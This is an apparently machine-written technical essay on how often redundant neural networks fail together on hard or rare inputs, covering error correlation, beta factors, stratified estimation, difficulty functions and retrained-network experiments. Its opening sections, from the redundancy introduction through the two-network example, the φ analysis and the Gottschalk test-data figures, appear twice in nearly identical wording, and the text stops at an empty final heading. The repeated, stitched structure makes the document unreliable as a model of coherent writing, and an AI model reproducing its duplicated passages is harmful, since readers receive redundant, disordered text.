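# Estimating how often neural networks fail together on hard and rare inputs

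## Low average correlation and joint failure on hard inputs

Redundancy is the practice of giving one task to two or more components, so that a system still works when one fails. Aircraft carry several instruments that estimate airspeed by different physical principles, and a nuclear reactor may have two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Engineers have proposed the same arrangement for neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to do a task such as recognising pedestrians. Each redundant component is called a channel. In the simplest design, two channels work in parallel and the system fails only if both fail. For example, a car with two pedestrian detectors brakes when either one detects a pedestrian.

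How much the second channel adds depends on how often both channels fail on the same input, which is called joint failure or co-failure. If the failures were statistically independent, so that a failure of one channel carried no information about the other, the joint failure rate would be the product of the two separate rates. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand inputs would then fail together once in a million. Testers can't assume that real channels fail independently, so they measure how strongly the failures are correlated. A correlation close to zero over a whole test set can be very weak evidence that joint failures are rare, because a small group of hard inputs may account for a large share of them and yet hardly change the correlation.

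### Two networks and their failures

In a hypothetical example, two networks, A and B, classify the same camera images. On the 99.9% of images that are ordinary, each network fails 2% of the time, independently of the other. The remaining 0.1% are hard, such as images of a pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of the headlight beam. Each network fails on half of these hard images, and both fail on 40% of them.

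| | Ordinary inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| A fails (B has the same rate) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02048 |
| Both fail | 0.0004 | 0.40 | 0.00080 |
| Both would fail if independent | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.00042 |
| B fails, given that A fails | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.039 |
| Error correlation φ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.019 |

The failure indicator F_A is 1 when network A answers an input incorrectly and 0 when it answers correctly, and F_B is defined the same way for network B. The failure rates p_A and p_B are the averages of F_A and F_B over a stated population of inputs. The joint failure rate p_AB is the average of the product F_A F_B, which is 1 only when both networks are wrong. Over all inputs, p_A is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.02048, and p_AB is 0.999 × 0.0004 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.00080.

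The covariance of the two indicators, Cov(F_A, F_B) = p_AB − p_A p_B, is the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds the figure for independent channels. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation:

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B)]

φ is the Pearson correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which tests 48 programs written by AI coding agents, gives the usual interpretation. A φ of 1 means two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, a φ near 0 means their failures overlap little, and a negative φ means each tends to succeed where the other fails. By this interpretation, A and B are nearly ideal partners, with a φ of 0.019.

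The joint failure rate is 0.00080, almost twice the 0.00042 that independence would give, and half of all joint failures come from the hard inputs, which are one in a thousand. The conditional rate P(B fails | A fails), which is p_AB divided by p_A, is 3.9% over all inputs. Among hard inputs it is 80%, so if A misses the pedestrian at the edge of the beam, B will usually miss the same pedestrian.

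φ stays low because the 2% failure rate on ordinary inputs dominates its denominator. Nearly 98% of A's failures are on ordinary images, where whether B fails is unrelated to whether A does. Even if both networks failed on every hard image, φ would rise only to 0.047. A φ below 0.05 therefore doesn't rule out a group of inputs on which the second network is useless.

φ can also fall while joint failures become more common. If each network fails independently on 5% of ordinary inputs instead of 2%, and failures on hard inputs stay the same, the joint failure rate more than triples, to 0.0029, while φ drops from 0.019 to 0.007. Something similar happens in practice. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies panels of language models that act as judges and describes a pattern it calls vulnerable-subgroup failure, in which the mean error correlation falls compared with the calibration data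 even as wrong majorities become more common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) likewise finds that the mean pairwise correlation understates how often every model in a pool is wrong at once.

### A small φ next to a small failure rate

Whether a φ of 0.019 counts as small depends on what stands beside it. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work this out for two networks with the same failure rate p. When p is small,

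p_AB ≈ φp + p²

The p² term is the joint failure rate if the networks fail independently, and φp is what correlation adds. The p² term is at least as large as φp only if φ is no larger than p. In the invented case, φ and p are both about 0.02, so the joint failure rate is about double the independent figure. The same φ raises the joint failure rate by a larger factor when the networks fail less often. If each network failed once in ten thousand inputs and φ were 0.01, the joint failure rate would be about a hundred times the independent figure.

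A φ of 0.01 means that a second channel can cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100 at most, however reliable each channel is. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate what such a correlation means for testing in automated driving. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a perception system is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Using two independent networks, each tested separately, would reduce that to about 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, the requirement rises to 36.9 billion, and they remark that correlations this low are rarely found in nature.

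Establishing that φ is low enough also takes a lot of test data. The uncertainty in a measured correlation near zero shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of test inputs. With 10,000 images it is about 0.01, so a true φ of 0.019 is only about two standard errors from zero, and a test could easily miss it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming a φ as small as a very reliable network's failure rate takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. I think this is the most damaging point in their paper, because the reason for wanting a low φ was to save test data.

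## Low average correlation and joint failure on hard inputs

Redundancy means giving one task to two or more components so that a system still works when one of them fails. Aircraft carry several instruments that estimate airspeed by different physical principles, and a nuclear reactor may have two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. Engineers have proposed the same arrangement for neural networks, which are programs that learn tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, from labelled examples. Each redundant component is called a channel. In the simplest design, two channels work in parallel and the system fails only if both fail. For example, a car with two pedestrian detectors brakes when either detects a pedestrian.

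How much the second channel adds depends on how often both channels fail on the same input, which is called joint failure or co-failure. If the failures were statistically independent, the joint failure rate would be the product of the two separate rates. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand inputs would then fail together once in a million. Testers can't assume that real channels fail independently, so they measure how strongly the failures are correlated. A correlation close to zero over a whole test set can be very weak evidence of independence, because a small group of hard inputs may account for a large share of all joint failures and yet barely change the correlation.

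### Two networks and their failures

In a hypothetical example, two networks, A and B, classify the same camera images. On the 99.9% of images that are ordinary, each network fails 2% of the time, independently of the other. The remaining 0.1% are hard, such as those showing a pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of the headlight beam. On these, each network fails 50% of the time, and both fail 40% of the time.

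| | Ordinary inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
| A fails (B has the same rate) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02048 |
| Both fail | 0.0004 | 0.40 | 0.00080 |
| Both would fail if independent | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.00042 |
| B fails, given that A fails | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.039 |
| Error correlation φ | 0 | 0.60 | 0.019 |

The failure indicator F_A equals 1 when network A answers an input wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly. F_B is defined the same way for network B. The failure rates p_A and p_B are the averages of F_A and F_B over a stated population of inputs. The joint failure rate p_AB is the average of the product F_A × F_B, which is 1 only when both networks are wrong. Over all inputs, p_A is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.02048, and p_AB is 0.999 × 0.0004 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.00080.

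The covariance of the two indicators, Cov(F_A, F_B) = p_AB − p_A p_B, is the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds the figure for independent channels. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation:

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B)]

φ is the Pearson correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares 48 AI-written versions of a program, gives the usual interpretation. A φ of 1 means two versions fail on exactly the same inputs, a φ near 0 means their failures overlap little, and a negative φ means their failures are anticorrelated. By that interpretation, A and B are a nearly ideal pair, with a φ of 0.019.

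A and B fail together at a rate of 0.00080, almost twice the 0.00042 that independence would give, and half of all joint failures come from one input in a thousand. P(B fails | A fails), which is p_AB divided by p_A, is 3.9% over all inputs but 80% among hard inputs. If A misses a pedestrian at the edge of the beam, for example, B will usually miss the same pedestrian.

φ stays low because nearly 98% of A's failures fall on ordinary images, where B's behaviour is unrelated to A's, and these failures make up almost all of the denominator. Even if both networks failed on every hard image, φ would rise only to 0.047. A tester who finds a φ below 0.05 therefore has not ruled out a group of inputs on which the second network is useless.

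φ can also fall while joint failures become more common. If each network fails independently on 5% of ordinary inputs instead of 2%, and the hard inputs stay as they were, the joint failure rate more than triples, to 0.0029, while φ drops from 0.019 to 0.007. Correlation can be misleading about joint error in real systems too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of language models that act as judges, describes what it calls vulnerable-subgroup failure, in which the mean error correlation is lower than in the calibration data even though wrong majorities are more common. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that the mean pairwise correlation understates how often every model in a pool is wrong at once.

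### A small correlation beside a small failure rate

Whether a φ of 0.019 counts as small depends on the failure rate beside it. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, work this out for two networks with the same failure rate p. When p is small,

p_AB ≈ φp + p²

Independent channels would have a joint failure rate of p², and a correlation of φ between their failures adds about φp. This addition is negligible only if φ is well below p. In the invented case both are about 0.02, so the joint failure rate is about double the independent rate. A given correlation multiplies the joint failure rate by more when the networks are better. If each failed once in ten thousand inputs and φ were 0.01, the joint failure rate would be about a hundred times the independent rate.

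If φ is 0.01, a second channel can cut the failure rate by a factor of at most about 100, however reliable each channel is. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, on their most favourable assumptions, directly demonstrating that a perception system for automated driving is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Using two independent networks would reduce this to about 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, the number rises to 36.9 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations this low seldom occur in nature.

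Testers also need a lot of data to establish that φ is low enough. The standard error of a measured correlation near zero is roughly one over the square root of the number of test inputs. With 10,000 images it is about 0.01, so a true φ of 0.019 is just under two standard errors from zero and a test could easily miss it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming φ is as small as the failure rate of a very reliable network takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is a problem because the reason for wanting a low φ was to reduce the amount of test data needed.

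### The beta factor

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent accidents, summarizes dependence with the beta factor. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to causes that the redundant components share. The beta factor β is the shared part as a fraction of λ, which is also the probability that a given failure is a common-cause failure. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and generic values for well-designed redundant equipment are roughly 1% to 10%.

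β differs from P(B fails | A fails), because two channels sometimes fail together by chance. In the invented case the conditional rate is 3.9%. About 2.0 percentage points of this are coincidence, the rate at which B fails anyway, and the other 1.9 are the excess. An engineer who fitted a beta factor to the whole test set would therefore get about 1.9%, near the good end of the usual range, for a pair of networks that fail together on 40% of hard inputs.

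Engineers often set β before they have any data on joint failures. The method in IEC 61508 scores a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions and converts the score to a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. The questions cover physical separation, design diversity, maintenance, staff training and the equipment's environment. None of the eight groups of questions covers which inputs are hard for both channels, although for trained networks that would be the most useful thing to know.

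Common-cause failures can be more frequent than expected even in the hardware that the checklist was meant for. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook had 5% for both. The counts also varied greatly between installations, some of which had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment while others had far too many. A single β averages over such differences, much as φ averages over ordinary and hard images. These figures are for valves and detectors and should not be applied to neural networks.

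Rausand points out another defect in the model when there are more than two channels. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every channel fail, so it cannot represent one that makes only two of three networks fail.

### Strata, slices and the operational profile

To find out where joint failures happen, a tester has to group the inputs. Strata divide all the inputs, for example by weather or time of day, so that each input belongs to exactly one stratum and the strata's shares add up to 1. A slice is any subset of inputs with something in common, such as "cyclists seen from behind". Slices may overlap, they need not cover all inputs, and a tester may discover one only after looking at the errors. A tester can combine the rates for strata into an overall rate, but cannot do this with the rates for overlapping slices.

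The shares come from the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the demand profile, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. They stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment and may vary considerably from one user or installation to another. Suppose the invented networks stay the same but hard images make up 1% of their inputs instead of 0.1%, as they might for a car that mostly drives at night. Each network's own failure rate rises by only about a fifth, to 0.0248, but the joint failure rate becomes five and a half times as high, at 0.0044.

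Failures are conditionally independent when they are independent given the input or its stratum. The two networks' failures are conditionally independent on ordinary images but not on hard ones. Even conditional independence in every stratum does not guarantee that failures are independent overall. Littlewood and colleagues explain that when one version fails on an unknown input, the failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which raises the probability that the other version fails too. They define difficulty as the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on a given input.

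### Splitting the covariance

Dependence between two networks thus has two possible sources, and a short derivation separates them. Let S be the stratum of a randomly drawn input, w_s the share of stratum s, and p_A(s), p_B(s) and p_AB(s) the failure rates inside it. By the definition of covariance, within any one stratum

p_AB(s) = p_A(s) p_B(s) + Cov(F_A, F_B | S = s)

Weighting each stratum by its share and adding up gives the overall joint failure rate:

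p_AB = E[p_A(S) p_B(S)] + E[Cov(F_A, F_B | S)]

where E is the average over strata. The overall failure rates are averages in the same way, p_A = E[p_A(S)] and p_B = E[p_B(S)]. Subtracting their product from both sides leaves

Cov(F_A, F_B) = E[Cov(F_A, F_B | S)] + Cov(p_A(S), p_B(S))

The within-stratum term, E[Cov(F_A, F_B | S)], measures the dependence that remains among inputs of the same kind, such as whether A's failure on an image already known to be hard still makes B's failure more likely. The between-stratum term, Cov(p_A(S), p_B(S)), measures the dependence that comes from shared difficulty. It is positive when B tends to fail more often in the strata where A fails more often.

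In the invented example, the ordinary images add nothing to the within-stratum term. The hard images have a covariance of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 and make up 0.001 of the images, so the term is 0.00015. The between-stratum term is the average product of the failure rates, 0.999 × 0.0004 + 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00065, minus p_A p_B = 0.00042, which leaves 0.00023. The two terms add up to the full covariance of 0.00038, and about three fifths of it comes from shared difficulty, the between-stratum term. Even if the two networks also failed independently on hard images, their overall rate of joint failure would still be higher than p_A p_B.

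The between-stratum term is zero if either network has the same failure rate in every stratum. It is negative if one network tends to fail more often in strata where the other fails less often. This might happen when a camera network that fails more often in the dark is paired with a radar network that fails more often around metal fences. The pair could then fail together less often than two independent channels.

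The two terms depend on how finely the tester divides the inputs, so they are not fixed measures of "true" dependence and mere difficulty. Suppose the hard images come in two equally common kinds. Each network fails on 88.7% of the first kind and 11.3% of the second, and within each kind the failures are independent. Each network still fails on half of all hard images, and both fail together on 40%, as before. A tester who treated the two kinds as separate strata would find no dependence within any stratum and would attribute the entire 0.00038 to shared difficulty.

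In the extreme case, each input is its own stratum. Littlewood and colleagues note that a program that has failed on an input will always fail on it until someone removes the fault. The same holds for a trained network whose output is fixed by its input. Once the input is known, F_A is constant and its covariance with anything is zero, so all the dependence is in the between-stratum term. A positive within-stratum term therefore shows only that the strata are too coarse to account for the joint failures, and does not identify a cause. A tester could always make the term zero by sorting inputs according to which networks failed on them, but this would explain nothing and would introduce selection bias, the error that comes from choosing groups with knowledge of the outcomes.

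### Estimating the joint failure rate from strata

The same sum over strata serves as an estimator. If a test uses n_s inputs from stratum s and both networks fail on k_s of them, the stratified estimate of the joint failure rate is

estimated p_AB = Σ w_s · (k_s / n_s)

with the shares w_s taken from the operational profile. The formula leaves the tester free to collect as many hard inputs as the budget allows, since the weights restore their proper place in the total.

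A random sample of 10,000 images would contain about 10 hard ones. It would show about eight joint failures, four of them on hard images, and any pattern in so few would be hard to see. If the tester instead collects 9,750 ordinary and 250 hard images, the standard error of p_AB (its typical sampling error) falls modestly, from 0.00028 to 0.00020. The standard error of the joint failure rate on hard images falls much more, from about 15 percentage points to about 3.

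The weights are then necessary. Dividing all joint failures by all 10,000 images would give about 0.0104, thirteen times the true rate, because hard images are now 25 times as common in the test set as in actual use. But the weights can also introduce error. A tester who believed that hard images were twice as common in actual use as they are would estimate p_AB at 0.0012 instead of 0.0008, however many images the test contained. The share of a rare condition is often the least certain number in the calculation.

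Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, use a version of this sum that needs no data on joint failures. They multiply the two channels' separate failure rates within each type of demand, then add the weighted products. This assumes conditional independence within each type, which they consider reasonable for hardware when all demands of a type need exactly the same equipment. They warn that if failure rates vary within a type, their worst-case figures will be too optimistic. For the invented networks, the shortcut gives 0.00065 instead of 0.00080. The difference of 0.00015 is the within-stratum term, which comes entirely from the hard images.

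### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A claim that two networks "often fail together on hard inputs" could refer to any of three numbers. The first is the overall joint failure rate, the probability that both fail on an input drawn from actual use, which is 0.00080 in the invented case. The second is the joint failure rate within the hard stratum, which is 0.40. The third is the dependence within the hard stratum, which measures how far the joint failure rate there exceeds the rate expected if the failures were independent. It can be expressed as a covariance of 0.15 or a φ of 0.60.

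Within a stratum, networks can have a high joint failure rate even when their failures are independent. Two networks that each fail independently on 90% of hard inputs have a φ of 0 and a joint failure rate of 81%. Two networks that each fail on 5% of hard inputs, and together on 4%, have a φ of 0.79 and a joint failure rate about one twentieth as large. The independent pair is much more dangerous on those inputs, but ranking the pairs by φ would suggest the opposite. φ is also a poor measure for comparing strata whose failure rates differ.

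The overall rate is the right number for counting joint failures in a large fleet over a long time if every joint failure does about the same harm, but that may well not be true. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that factors common to parallel components can make redundancy less effective, and gives an example in which a vehicle's tracking performance and the injury from a collision are statistically dependent, which raises the overall risk. Hard images are one input in a thousand and cause half of the joint failures. If a joint failure on a hard image did ten times the harm of one on an ordinary image, hard images would account for 91% of the expected harm.

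Hard inputs also tend to arrive together, because consecutive camera frames are much alike and darkness or glare lasts longer than one frame. If one frame in a thousand is hard and the hard frames are spread evenly, a camera that records 20 to 30 frames a second would meet one every 33 to 50 seconds, and the next frame would often correct the mistake. If the hard frames arrive together, they could instead fill a single stretch of 3.6 seconds in every hour. During that stretch the two networks miss together on 40% of the frames, so the overall rate of 0.00080 greatly understates the risk to a person in front of the car. Harm may therefore follow the joint failure rate inside the hard stratum more closely than the overall rate or φ.

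Inputs that are hard for a network are not necessarily dangerous, however. Both networks may fail on a blurred sign that has no bearing on the drive. The reverse also happens. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that fatal accidents with driving assistants have begun in situations that a human would not have thought critical. They therefore keep apparently harmless frames in their estimate of the test data required, because excluding them would mean assuming without proof that someone can tell hazardous situations from harmless ones. A tester who wants to estimate harm needs evidence about both the stratum of difficult images and the stratum of dangerous ones.

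## Difficulty measured by building many versions

The difficulty of an input x is the probability θ(x) that a randomly drawn version fails on it. A tester can estimate θ(x) by building many versions of the same component and finding the share that fail on x. Two channels are too few for this, because each one either fails on x or doesn't. Software engineers collected versions in this way long before anyone trained the same neural network thousands of times, and much of the theory of joint failure comes from their work.

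### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification, and each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a reference program.

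Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, and eight of the 27 failed together on two inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. A shared education does not seem to explain it, since all the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

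Some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

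In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) recalls a dispute over whether results from students apply to professionals. Knight and Leveson had noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Bishop also notes that the specification contains many OR operations, in which an error in one term reaches the output only if all the other terms are false. An input that makes the other terms false therefore exposes the errors of every program at once. According to Bishop, this could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as frequent as independence predicts, even if the programs' internal errors were independent. The size of the excess may therefore be unusual, but the masking still shows how some inputs can be harder than others for every program.

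### Variation in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee had published a general explanation in 1985. Their model has two random draws. One picks an input from the operational profile, and the other picks a version from the population of all programs that a development process might produce, each with its own probability. For a given input x, two versions drawn independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the expected joint failure rate:

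E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty over inputs, and corresponds to the between-stratum term of the covariance split when every input is its own stratum. Because a variance can't be negative, two versions from the same process fail together, on average, at least as often as they would under independence. The rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

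Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula with four possible programs and five inputs. All four programs are correct on the input that makes up 99% of use, while θ on the rare inputs ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. The expected failure rate of one program is 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together at a rate of 0.000034. The actual rate is 0.0037, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

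Knight and Leveson's counts allow a similar calculation for real programs. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 in a million, so nearly all of the joint failure rate comes from Var(θ). Once one program has failed, the probability that another fails on the same input rises from 0.07% to 1.8%. Even so, the average pair fails together about 50 times less often than the average single program fails.

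### Two development processes

The two versions could instead come from different processes, with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989 by giving each process its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The expected joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for process A tend to be easy for process B. The pair would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call a rather contrived case.

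Bishop describes a mechanism for negative correlation from an experiment with programs for a simple reactor protection system. One program had a fault whose only effect was to output 1 when the correct value was 0, and another had a fault whose only effect was to output 0 when the correct value was 1. These two faults could therefore never make both programs fail on the same input.

Different difficulty functions do not guarantee a negative covariance, however, because two processes may differ in many ways while the same inputs are hard for both. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to neural networks, states that failures will be negatively correlated if the difficulty functions differ, but the equation shows only that they can be. Littlewood and colleagues add that the less reliable process may fail so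 often that a mixed pair is worse than two versions from the more reliable process.

### Bounds from partial knowledge of difficulty

Nobody knows θ(x) for every input of a real system, but a bound on the joint failure rate requires much less. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, derive several bounds for versions drawn independently from one process. If θ(hi) is the highest difficulty of any input, then θ(x)² is at most θ(hi) × θ(x) for every x. Averaging over inputs gives

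joint failure rate ≤ θ(hi) × single failure rate

A tester who also knows the lowest difficulty, θ(lo), can do better. Every θ(x) lies between the two extremes, so the product (θ(hi) − θ(x)) × (θ(x) − θ(lo)) is never negative. Multiplying it out and averaging gives

joint failure rate ≤ (θ(hi) + θ(lo)) × single failure rate − θ(hi) θ(lo)

The joint rate reaches this bound when every input has either the highest or the lowest difficulty.

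Now suppose that the tester knows only the ratio k = θ(hi)/θ(lo). Replacing θ(hi) with kθ(lo), and choosing the θ(lo) that makes the right-hand side as large as possible, gives

joint failure rate ≤ (k + 1)²/(4k) × (single failure rate)²

In this worst case, θ(hi) equals (k + 1)/2 times the single failure rate. Since θ(hi) can't exceed 1, the formula holds only when the single failure rate is at most 2/(k + 1). Above that rate, the tester has to use the previous bound with θ(hi) = 1 and θ(lo) = 1/k.

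| k | Largest ratio of joint rate to independent rate | Highest single failure rate for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 0.020 |

The value 2.25 comes from Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen's analysis of about 3,000 first releases of programs for a fairly simple mathematical problem with two input variables. Bishop and Strigini report that the difficulty surface ranged from 0.1012 to 0.2282. Two programs drawn from this population would therefore fail together at most about 17% more often than independent ones, whatever the operational profile. So difficulty can be nearly uniform across inputs, but these programs failed on 10% to 23% of attempts and had little in common with safety software.

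With k = 100 and a failure rate of 0.001 for a single version, the joint failure rate could be as high as 0.0000255, compared with 0.000001 if versions failed independently. In the worst case, one input in 101 is hard, with a θ of about 0.05, and the others have a θ of about 0.0005. Half of all failures then occur on the few hard inputs, where a second version is most likely to fail too.

This is why a very low θ(lo) makes the bound worse. If versions almost never fail on easy inputs, a given failure rate must come mainly from hard ones, so failures coincide more often. Bishop and Strigini note that a good bound needs evidence that the easiest inputs are "bad enough". Fixing faults on easy inputs lowers each version's failure rate but may leave the joint rate almost unchanged, so the pair looks worse relative to independence even though joint failures haven't increased.

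The extremes must also be the difficulties of individual inputs. In the example of the two pedestrian detectors, the average failure rates of 0.02 for ordinary images and 0.50 for hard ones would suggest a k of 25. But if the hard images are of two kinds, with difficulties of 0.887 and 0.113, the true k is 44. A tester who calculated k from averages over strata would therefore get a bound that is too optimistic.

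Estimating the extremes before building the versions is even harder. Bishop and Strigini try this for an industrial safety system, using fault counts from 96 programs for industrial controllers and assuming that difficulty is proportional to the amount of logic an input needs. They estimate θ(hi) at 0.0378 and θ(lo) at 0.0066. If each version fails at a rate of 0.01, the formula for k then gives a joint failure rate of at most about 0.0002, twice the 0.0001 expected if the versions failed independently. Their table gives 0.00026, which doesn't follow from the formula. They call the method preliminary and warn that a flaw in a specification shared by both versions would break the assumption of conditional independence.

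### Retrained networks as versions

Most experiments with multiple versions of a program were small because the versions were expensive to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to start such experiments again. Making another version of a neural network takes only another training run. A new random seed changes the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so the new network errs on somewhat different inputs.

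Jordan (2023) built the largest collection, described in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, by training small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Jordan ran each of four training durations 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Networks trained for the longest duration averaged 94.42% accuracy. The share of runs that misclassified a test image x estimates θ(x) with almost no sampling error. For example, one image had a θ of 0.638 and another 0.393.

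Jordan concludes that these networks make approximately independent errors, meaning that a network's error on one image hardly changes the probability that the same network errs on another. Redundancy needs a different kind of independence, between two networks' errors on the same image. Those errors are strongly dependent because of the variation in θ.

The joint failure rate can be calculated from Jordan's figures. If errors on different images are uncorrelated, the variance of the test error between runs is the average of θ(1 − θ) divided by the number of images. Jordan's per-image rates predict a standard deviation of 0.145%, close to the observed 0.149%. With 10,000 test images, the predicted value implies that θ(1 − θ) averages about 0.021. The joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals the average of θ minus this amount, or 0.0558 − 0.021 = 0.035. Independent failures would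 give 0.0031, so the networks are far from independent even without separating out the hard images. When one network misclassifies an image, another trained in the same way does so 62% of the time, and the error correlation φ is about 0.60.

For tasks with two classes, a property called class-wise calibration gives an even simpler result. A training procedure has this property if, among images that a share q of its runs call positive, a share q really are positive. On such images a single network is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q). Two networks are both wrong with probability

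q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

which is exactly half as much. The second network therefore halves the failure rate, however low that rate is. A network that fails once in 1,000 inputs would have a partner that fails with it once in 2,000, not once in a million. Jordan tested a formula for the variance between runs that rests on the same property, using 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly. The halving applies to an average over data like the training data. Calibration may fail on a rare group of inputs or on a new kind of image, and the joint failure rate there could be higher or lower.

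Much smaller collections show the same concentration. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compares the saved predictions of twelve training runs of one model, which used different seeds and training sets of different sizes. On 1,000 test items, all twelve versions were right on 92.0% and all were wrong on 1.8%, so retraining changed the outcome on only 6.2%. Any two versions therefore fail together on at least 1.8% of the items. Because some difficulties appear to be very close to 0 and others very close to 1, the bounds from θ(hi) and k are almost uninformative, and a tester has to estimate the average of θ² directly.

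Estimating the average of θ² over many inputs takes fewer runs than estimating each input's failure probability θ. If m of R versions fail on an input, an unbiased estimate of θ² is m(m − 1)/[R(R − 1)], the share of pairs in which both fail. Averaging this over many inputs gives an unbiased estimate even with two runs. Identifying which inputs are hard takes more runs. If 90% of versions get an input wrong, all twelve versions in a sample would fail on it 28% of the time, so twelve runs can't reliably distinguish it from an input that every version gets wrong.

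Rare inputs pose a separate problem, because a test set may not contain them. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) avoids this by checking small networks on every legal input. On a task that involves counting repeated values, one network failed on all six inputs with a maximum count of seven and on 36 of the 216 with a maximum count of six. It was right on the other 335,700 inputs. A random test of 10,000 inputs would miss all 42 failures more than a quarter of the time.

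### What the population contains

θ(x) has no meaning for a network until someone specifies the population from which it comes. In Jordan's experiments the architecture, training data and all other settings are fixed, and only the seed varies. A population in which each network also gets newly collected training data has a different θ(x). If a common training set labels cyclists wrongly, for instance, nearly every network trained on it may fail on cyclists, although networks with separately collected data might not. Two channels that share a training set belong to the narrower population, and difficulties from the wider one could make their failures look less dependent than they are.

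Changing the training process can also move difficulty from some inputs to others. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, extra training examples with many repeated values corrected a sorting network on five particular inputs for every tested seed, but increased the total number of failures. A pair with one network from each process could not fail together on those five inputs. Littlewood and Miller's model describes this kind of difference, but here the second network in the pair is worse overall.

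Different models may still find the same inputs hard. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every tested model misclassified. If all images had been equally hard, chance would have produced between 0 and 3. The paper lists several possible causes: the images themselves, bias from training, and training data and architectures that the models share. The count shows that difficulty varies greatly between images, but it can't separate these causes. If an image is ambiguous or its label is wrong, training more versions will not remove the joint failure.

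### From the average to one pair

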